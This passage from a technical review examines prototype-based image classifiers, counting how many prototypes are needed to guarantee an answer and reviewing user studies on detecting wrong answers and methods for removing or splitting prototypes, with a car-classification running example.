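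These explanations consist of pairs of one patch and one prototype, and the car network has 49 × 1,960 = 96,040 possible pairs. On a sample of five photographs per car model, the first method's explanations averaged 5,072 pairs, or 992 for correct answers. Each top-k prototype is compared with all 49 patches, so the 24.9 prototypes correspond to about 1,220 pairs. Using the geometry therefore made the explanations longer for cars, though it shortened them for correct answers on some datasets of small images. The paper gives no result on cars for the refinement, which exceeded the two-day time limit on some of the datasets with larger images.

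### Other types of prototype network

Soria, Grastien and colleagues extended the method to other types of prototype network in *Beyond L2* (August 2026). They tested it on birds, 37 breeds of cats and dogs, and 102 kinds of flowers, but not on cars. The table gives the average number of prototypes needed to guarantee the answer, with the standard deviation where they report it. In the Gaussian network, each prototype is a bell-shaped distribution around a point, with its own width.

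| Network | Birds | Cats and dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 ± 218 | 99 ± 72 | 199 ± 254 |
| ProtoPool | 67 ± 44 | – | – |
| TesNet | 58 ± 156 | about 16 | 295 ± 166 |
| Gaussian network | 95 ± 211 | 63 ± 34 | 257 ± 237 |
| PIP-Net, top-k | 18 ± 38 | 131 ± 13 | 135 ± 29 |
| PIP-Net, starting from the predicted class | about 216 | 30 ± 16 | 103 ± 55 |

The last row uses a procedure designed for PIP-Net's sparse weights. It starts with every prototype that has a weight for the predicted class, which gives the exact total for that class. No score in PIP-Net can exceed 1, so an upper limit on each rival's total is easy to compute. The procedure then finds the strongest remaining rival and adds the prototype whose actual score lowers that rival's limit most. In effect, it lists the evidence for the answer and then the evidence the rivals lack, much as Lipton's rule requires.

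Soria and colleagues' own figures show that TesNet needs fewer prototypes than PIP-Net on cats and dogs, about 16 (4.4% of its total) against 30, although they write that PIP-Net needs the fewest on all three datasets. The number of prototypes is the better guide to whether anyone could use the explanation, because a person has to look at every picture on the list. Soria and colleagues argue instead that the share of a network's prototypes is a better measure of interpretability. By that measure, ProtoPool does worse than ProtoPNet on birds, with 30% against 16%, because it has far fewer prototypes in total.

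The standard deviations support the doubt about the averages for cars. For three of the networks on birds, the standard deviation is more than twice the average. Since the number of prototypes can't be negative, a few photographs must need a very large number, and most probably need fewer than the average. The car results may be skewed in the same way. The results also vary from one trained network to another. On birds, ProtoPNet needed 239 prototypes in the 2025 paper and 314 in the 2026 paper. On flowers, it needed 288 and then 199. The figure of 24.9 for cars comes from a single network, so another might well need a third more or a third fewer.

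For a ProtoPNet that classifies birds, the top-k procedure took about one second per photograph, while the method that uses spheres took more than 40 minutes on average. A developer could therefore run the top-k procedure for every prediction and print the number of prototypes it needs, instead of always showing ten.

### Score patterns that no photograph produces

The definition of an abductive latent explanation concerns images, but the procedure checks every combination of scores within the limits, which makes it stricter than the definition. If a list passes, no image with the same facts can get another answer, but a list can fail even when no such image exists. In the car example, a list of two prototypes fails because B could reach 5.37 points. That would take a car on which B's grille, headlamp and wheel all match as well as A's headlamp does, while A's wheel doesn't match at all.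 Perhaps no photograph of a car has those scores.

The problem is clearer with duplicate prototypes. If projection makes two prototypes identical, they always have the same score, but the procedure allows one to score 5 while the other scores 0. So 24.9 is the number of prototypes this kind of proof needs for cars, and shorter lists might be enough for all real photographs.

Unusual scores can also occur in practice. Hoffmann and colleagues used invisible noise to move a prototype's best match from a bird's head to its belly. A guarantee that covers more than ordinary photographs therefore makes sense for a safety-critical system that an attacker might target. A weaker condition may be enough for someone who wants to know why the network took an Audi for a 2012 model, for example that the answer stays the same when the network keeps only the displayed prototypes. In the car example, two prototypes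 meet this condition, because A would have 4.83 points and B none.

A list that fails the procedure is incomplete but not false. A's grille scored 3.04 and its headlamp 1.79, and both scores counted towards the answer. The list misleads only viewers who take it for the whole reason. Soria and colleagues are right that showing a fixed number of prototypes makes this mistake more likely, but a much shorter addition than a guaranteed list would reduce it. The panel could print the totals of the two leading classes and how much of each comes from hidden prototypes. For cars A and B, a panel with two prototypes would then show that it leaves out 0.69 of A's 5.53 points and all of B's 3.08.

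## What people learn from the panel and what they can correct

A panel can help users notice that the network's answer is wrong, or spot a bad prototype and remove or change it. Researchers have tested both uses with people, mostly on photographs of birds.

### Why wrong answers look convincing

Suppose a network labels a 2007 Audi S4 as the 2012 model. The panel shows the regions that best match 2012 prototypes, perhaps a door, a mirror and the roofline, which look much the same on both cars. A viewer who starts from the label and looks for resemblances will find several. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and overlook evidence against it.

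A study can detect this bias only if it includes wrong answers. If every answer is correct, a person who accepts them all without looking gets the same perfect score as one who checks each panel carefully.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) included both correct and wrong answers. They ran 19 studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 50 people in each. The average participant had heard of machine learning but barely knew the basics. The studies compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with Grad-CAM and BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions and shows it as a heat map. All four methods explained classifications of birds, not cars. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations. After trial runs, they also left out most of ProtoPNet's numbers and showed mainly the pairs of matching regions. Even so, a ProtoPNet session took 13.6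 minutes on average, about twice as long as one with Grad-CAM.

In the agreement task, participants saw one answer at a time with its explanation and judged whether the answer was correct. These are the results for birds:

| Explanation | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
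| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |

The last column shows how well people could tell correct answers from wrong ones. ProtoPNet did best, but people still accepted more than half of its wrong answers. If the study had tested only correct answers, ProtoPNet would have looked successful, because people accepted 73.2% of its correct answers.

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust a network even when it is wrong. Their design supports a narrower conclusion, because no group judged the answers without explanations. The species names were hidden, so such a group would have had no basis for judging. People may accept most of a computer's answers whatever it shows them, and the explanations may have done too little to change that. *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022) describes a study that compares results with and without explanations.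 Its 149 participants predicted a classifier's answers for 60 images, seeing each image either alone or with its four nearest neighbours.

### Choosing among four explanations

People who judge a single answer can always accept it, so Kim and colleagues also set a distinction task, in which participants saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the class they thought was correct. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the network's own answer was correct, participants were right 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree.

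Grad-CAM's lead disappeared when the network was wrong. Participants then picked the right class only 26.4% of the time, although they could still identify the network's choice 53.6% of the time. The maps seem to have shown the network's choice more than the right answer. Kim and colleagues give no figures for wrong answers from the two prototype networks in this task, so ProtoPNet, at 54.5%, may have the same weakness. The ProtoConcepts user study doesn't settle this either, since its questions were only about the network's choice. Wrong answers about cars needed many more prototypes to guarantee them than right answers did, so the number of prototypes needed may be a better warning than the pictures.

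Participants also rated how similar the matched regions looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the network's similarity scores was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. This is strong evidence that ProtoTree's scores did not reflect how similar the regions looked to participants.

The evidence for ProtoPNet is less clear. Its scores are not comparable between photographs, so Kim and colleagues used rank correlations, which were −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other. They treat a negative correlation as a sign of agreement, but neither correlation was statistically significant. The reported p-values are consistent with only ten data points, probably the ten prototypes of a class. A test with so few points would often miss even a moderate relationship.

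ProtoTree's poor results do not seem to come from its tree structure, since participants answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple decision tree correctly. Kim and colleagues also ran a version in which people picked the first step of ProtoTree's reasoning that they disagreed with. These participants were 52.8% accurate, no better than guessing whether the answer was right.

Participants valued the explanations even though these rarely helped them find mistakes. On average, they would switch to a network without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk task such as identifying birds, or 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one such as autonomous driving. Their ratings of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 after they saw their scores, on a scale where 3 meant fair and 4 good.

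### Clear parts, similar parts and predictable answers

Davoodi and colleagues criticise HIVE for covering only two prototype networks, and only on birds, and for relying on fine-grained ratings, which people use inconsistently. They also object that its boxes can include areas the network hardly responded to, and that it groups the prototypes by class and hides their scores, whereas the network compares all of them. The objection to ratings applies more to the similarity correlations than to the distinction task, where people picked one of four options.

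Their own study covered six prototype networks, including two not yet discussed here. Deformable ProtoPNet uses prototypes made of pieces that can shift position, and SPARROW adds loss terms to make prototypes more distinct and narrower in scope. For comparison, they included ACE, a method that groups similar image segments but doesn't use them to classify. The images came from the bird dataset, Stanford Cars and a set of seven kinds of cats, dogs and related animals. Participants saw outlines instead of boxes around the most activated areas.

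Davoodi and colleagues asked about three things separately:

- whether the marked part of a prototype image shows an identifying part of the subject and nothing else
- whether the marked region of a new photograph shows the same thing as the prototype
- whether people can tell from the ten highest-scoring prototypes which class the network chose

For the first two, participants saw two examples side by side and could select one, both or neither. The table gives the percentage they selected and, in the last column, the percentage of the network's answers they predicted correctly.

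| Method | Clear prototype | Similar match | Answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | – |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

The figures combine all three datasets, so they do not show how any network did on cars alone. ProtoPool reached only 49.5% accuracy on cars, far below its published accuracy, so poor training may explain part of its low scores.

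The results in the middle column are the most damaging for prototype explanations. People saw a clear part in nearly all of TesNet's prototypes but accepted fewer than half of its matches. The instructions may have lowered these figures somewhat. They asked people to choose the more similar pair, although "both" was also an option, so people could have passed over an acceptable match for a better one. But the question about clear prototypes had the same format, and TesNet still reached 95.2% on it.

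Participants could achieve the high figures in the last column without looking at the pictures. Each prototype came with a number for its class and a confidence relative to the top match, so they could add up the evidence for each number. The result shows that people can follow ProtoPNet's final sum, but not that they understand why each part matched. ProtoPool's prototypes each came with three class numbers, which made the sum much harder to follow.

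This test used only photographs for which the network gave the same answer with its ten highest-scoring prototypes as with all of them. Davoodi and colleagues measured how often that happens on birds. ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet kept most of their answers with ten prototypes, but ProtoPool kept only 12% of its answers with ten and 39% with 100 of its 202 prototypes. For this ProtoPool, a ten-picture panel would usually leave out prototypes that the answer depended on.

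That result is hard to reconcile with Soria and colleagues' finding that their ProtoPool for birds needed an average of 67 prototypes to guarantee its answer. A guaranteed answer stays the same even if the scores of all hidden prototypes drop to zero, so most answers should have survived with 100 prototypes. The two trained networks probably differ a great deal, and neither figure should be treated as typical of ProtoPool.

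Davoodi and colleagues also found that TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the seven kinds of animals with a single prototype for each, even though the prototypes had little visible similarity to the regions they matched. As with the bird classifier that used pictures of car parts, a photograph of a fox only has to be closer to the fox prototype than to the other six to be classified correctly.

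### Showing images from rival classes

In *PCNN* (2023), Nguyen, Chen and colleagues tested whether pictures from other likely classes help people catch mistakes, using whole training images instead of parts. In an earlier study, *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), participants who worked on birds saw six images of the predicted species before each decision. According to Nguyen and colleagues, these participants accepted 81.5% of the wrong answers.

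The new study had 60 participants without special knowledge of birds. One group saw the five training images of the predicted species that were closest to the photograph. The other saw the closest image from each of the five most probable species. Each person judged 30 answers, drawn from a pool of 300 correct and 300 wrong ones.

| Judgment | Five images of the predicted species | One image from each of five species |
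|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| All judgments that were right | 54.6% | 64.6% |

The pictures of rival species more than doubled the share of mistakes that people caught, but they also led people to reject more correct answers. The overall gain of ten points depends on the study's unusually high share of wrong answers. The classifier itself was 88.6% accurate, so someone who accepted every answer would be right that often. If people behaved the same way at that error rate as they did in the study, those who saw only the predicted species would be right about 83% of the time, and those who saw rival species about 76%.

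The rival pictures would raise the share of right judgments only if the network misclassified more than about 29% of photographs. They could still be worthwhile at a lower error rate if missing a mistake does much more harm than raising a false alarm. For example, a user who suspects that the Audi's model year is wrong would probably want to see the 2007 car even if the label is usually correct.

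Nguyen and colleagues used the rival images to improve a car classifier, though they did not test people on cars. For each of the ten most probable classes, the program finds the training image nearest to the new photograph. A second network, the comparator, estimates how likely it is that the two images show the same class, and the program multiplies this estimate by the classifier's probability for that class. Suppose the classifier gives the 2007 Audi a probability of 0.50 and the 2012 Audi 0.40, and the comparator gives their nearest images 0.3 and 0.9. The products are 0.15 and 0.36, so the answer changes from the 2007 Audi to the 2012 Audi.

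On Stanford Cars, this raised accuracy from 89.7% to 91.1% with a ResNet-50 and from 83.0% to 86.0% with a weaker ResNet-34. In a speed test with a ResNet-50, classification took about seven times as long. The nearest images affect the answer, but people still can't see why the classifier produced its first probabilities or why the comparator produced its estimates, because both are ordinary neural networks.

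#### Studies from 2026

Newer studies often give people an easier task than detecting mistakes. In *ProDG* (2026), participants saw two explanations for an image, one based on the classes the network responded to most strongly and one based on random classes. They had to choose the one that matched the image better, and they did significantly better than chance on ImageNet. A random class is usually easy to rule out, so this is weak evidence that people could do the same with two model years of one car.

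*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a concept stays the same from one image to the next. Its method assigns every image patch to exactly one concept, such as a wheel, and separately records what kind of wheel it is. The five-spoke and seven-spoke wheels of the two Audis could then share a concept but differ in this second description. Pardyl and colleagues tested the method on cars, among other datasets. They report that its concepts are more consistent than those of language-based methods, and that a user study confirms this. Consistent concepts should make a panel easier to read, but HIVE suggests that researchers still need to test whether people then notice more mistakes.

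### Removing a prototype

If several prototypes of the 2012 Audi show a dealer's watermark, a user may want the network to stop relying on it. Deleting those prototypes is simple, but other parts of the network may have learned the watermark too.

*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) introduced ProtoPDebug, which retrains the network after each round of corrections. For every prototype, the user sees the training images that activate it most and can mark it as forbidden or worth keeping. The program cuts out the area that contains 95% of the activation and stores its features. During retraining, one loss term penalises prototypes that respond to forbidden cut-outs, and another rewards prototypes that respond to those worth keeping. Marking one watermark as forbidden can therefore discourage similar prototypes throughout the network.

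Bontempelli and colleagues first tested this on five bird species after adding coloured squares to the training images of three of them. With one marked example of each square, ProtoPDebug did as well on new photographs as a network trained without the squares. An older method did not reach that level even with masks of the relevant pixels for every training image.

They then chose five species for which the background misled the network particularly badly. Two rounds of corrections raised the average F1 score from 0.56 to 0.62. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of a class's images that the network finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class. Four species improved and one got slightly worse. On chest X-rays, where the network had learned features of the image source instead of signs of COVID-19, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54. These are large gains, but the tests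 concentrated on data with known problems, so a car network with few misleading cues would improve less.

The network mostly stopped using the forbidden cues, but it began using others. For one bird species, the prototypes first showed tree branches. After the user forbade these, a prototype showed a chain that also appeared in photographs of that species, and the user had to forbid that as well. Similarly, a car network that is corrected only once could stop relying on a watermark and start relying on a showroom floor.

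#### Choosing among equally accurate networks

Retraining can take hours, and nothing guarantees that the network will obey the correction. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid it by changing only the weights of the last layer. A Rashomon set is the set of all models that do a task about equally well. Their method, Proto-RSet, keeps the backbone and prototypes of a trained network fixed and describes every set of weights that gives nearly the lowest training loss. Near the best weights w*, the extra loss from using other weights w is approximately

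½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where the matrix H describes how quickly the loss rises in each direction. The weights whose extra loss stays below a chosen limit, usually 10% of the lowest loss, form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in many dimensions. To remove a prototype, the program keeps only the part of the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is 0. If there is no such part, the program warns the user that removal would cost too much.

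Suppose a car model has two door prototypes that always get the same score, each with a weight of 1. Only the sum of the two weights affects the class score, so weights of 0 and 2 work equally well. If the user removes the first prototype, the program can double the weight of the second. Similarly, in a network trained to recognize birds, removing one prototype of the least auklet raised another's weight from 5.0 to 9.0.

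Donnelly and colleagues removed up to 100 random prototypes from networks that classify birds, cars and dogs, using six backbones for each dataset. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, and each removal took at most a few seconds. Setting the removed prototypes' weights to 0 without adjusting the other weights lowered accuracy. Refitting the other weights after each removal also preserved accuracy but took far longer.

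To test the method with users, they added coloured squares to the training images of 100 bird species and asked people to remove every prototype that showed only a square. The 31 participants whose results counted removed an average of 81 prototypes in 34 minutes. Applying the same removals in different ways changed accuracy as follows:

| Method | Average change in accuracy | Standard deviation | Computing time |
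|---|---|---|---|
| Weights set to 0, no other change | −6.4 points | 2.9 | almost none |
| Last layer retrained | −0.6 points | 0.6 | 8.4 minutes |
| ProtoPDebug | +0.8 points | 10.4 | 93.7 minutes |
| Proto-RSet | −0.5 points | 0.7 | 2.1 minutes |

ProtoPDebug had the best average but a large standard deviation, so some users ended up with a much worse network. Proto-RSet was fast and predictable but did not make the network more accurate on photographs without squares.

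The task was harder for people than these figures make it look. Of the 51 people who finished, Donnelly and colleagues excluded 20 because they found fewer than a tenth of the 27 clearest cases or removed more than two prototypes from images without squares. The other 31 removed three times as many prototypes as there were clear cases. A watermark or a compression mark would be harder to recognise than a coloured square.

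#### Whether the cue is really gone

Donnelly and colleagues also applied the corrections of one user who had found all 27 clear cases, then looked for squares in the resulting networks. ProtoPDebug's network still had 21 prototypes (6.3%) that mostly showed a square. Proto-RSet's had seven (0.5%), and the user had marked none of them. The percentages exaggerate the difference because Proto-RSet's network had about four times as many prototypes.

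Proto-RSet gives a removed prototype a weight of 0, so it can no longer affect the answer. But the backbone is unchanged, and the weight often moves to other prototypes. Because receptive fields are large, one of these may show a bumper while its vector also encodes the watermark next to it. The watermark may then keep much of its influence after it disappears from the panel, and counting the visible squares would not reveal it.

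A direct test would be to add the watermark or square to new photographs and check whether the network's answers change. Donnelly and colleagues tested accuracy only on photographs without squares, so their results do not show how much the edited network still responds to the squares. The unchanged accuracy could mean that the network now uses better evidence, or that it still uses the same evidence through other prototypes.

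The warning proved useful in a network for skin lesions. Donnelly and colleagues wanted to remove ten of its 21 prototypes because these lay outside the lesion or duplicated others. Removing nine raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program warned against removing the tenth, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. The network apparently depended on something that looked medically irrelevant. After adding 25 randomly chosen prototypes, they could remove all ten, along with nine of the new ones that showed mostly background, and accuracy returned to 70.4%. The new prototypes may have supplied better evidence or another way to detect the same cue, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

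### Splitting a prototype in two

A prototype that responds to both headlamps and wheels is not necessarily wrong, but its pictures are confusing. Michalski and colleagues let users divide such a prototype instead of deleting it. Their method, YoursProtoP, works on PIP-Net:

1. The program copies the prototype and its weights.
2. The user labels its image patches as concept A, concept B or something else.
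3. The program trains one copy to respond to A and the other to B, while nearly everything else stays fixed.
4. The program refits the weights that link the two copies to the classes.

PIP-Net's prototype activations sum to 1 at each position in the grid, so training the first copy to respond more strongly to headlamps tends to weaken the second copy's response to them. Another loss term keeps both copies from responding to unrelated patches.

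The 18 people who had examined the ten most mixed car prototypes also split those they found inconsistent. They judged 84.2% of the split prototypes more consistent than before. The work took just under ten minutes and about 113 decisions per person. Their sorting agreed with the program's automatic grouping 78% of the time, compared with 92% for birds. The program could therefore do part of the work, but it would sometimes divide car parts differently from a person.

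The people who made these judgments had requested the changes themselves, so they may have judged the results more favourably. For birds, purity can also be measured objectively using part labels. Automatically splitting ten prototypes raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90, and the network's accuracy stayed at 84.3%. Michalski and colleagues give no accuracy after splitting for cars. In their tests on computer-generated birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew, so splitting every mixed prototype in a car network could reduce accuracy even if splitting ten did not.
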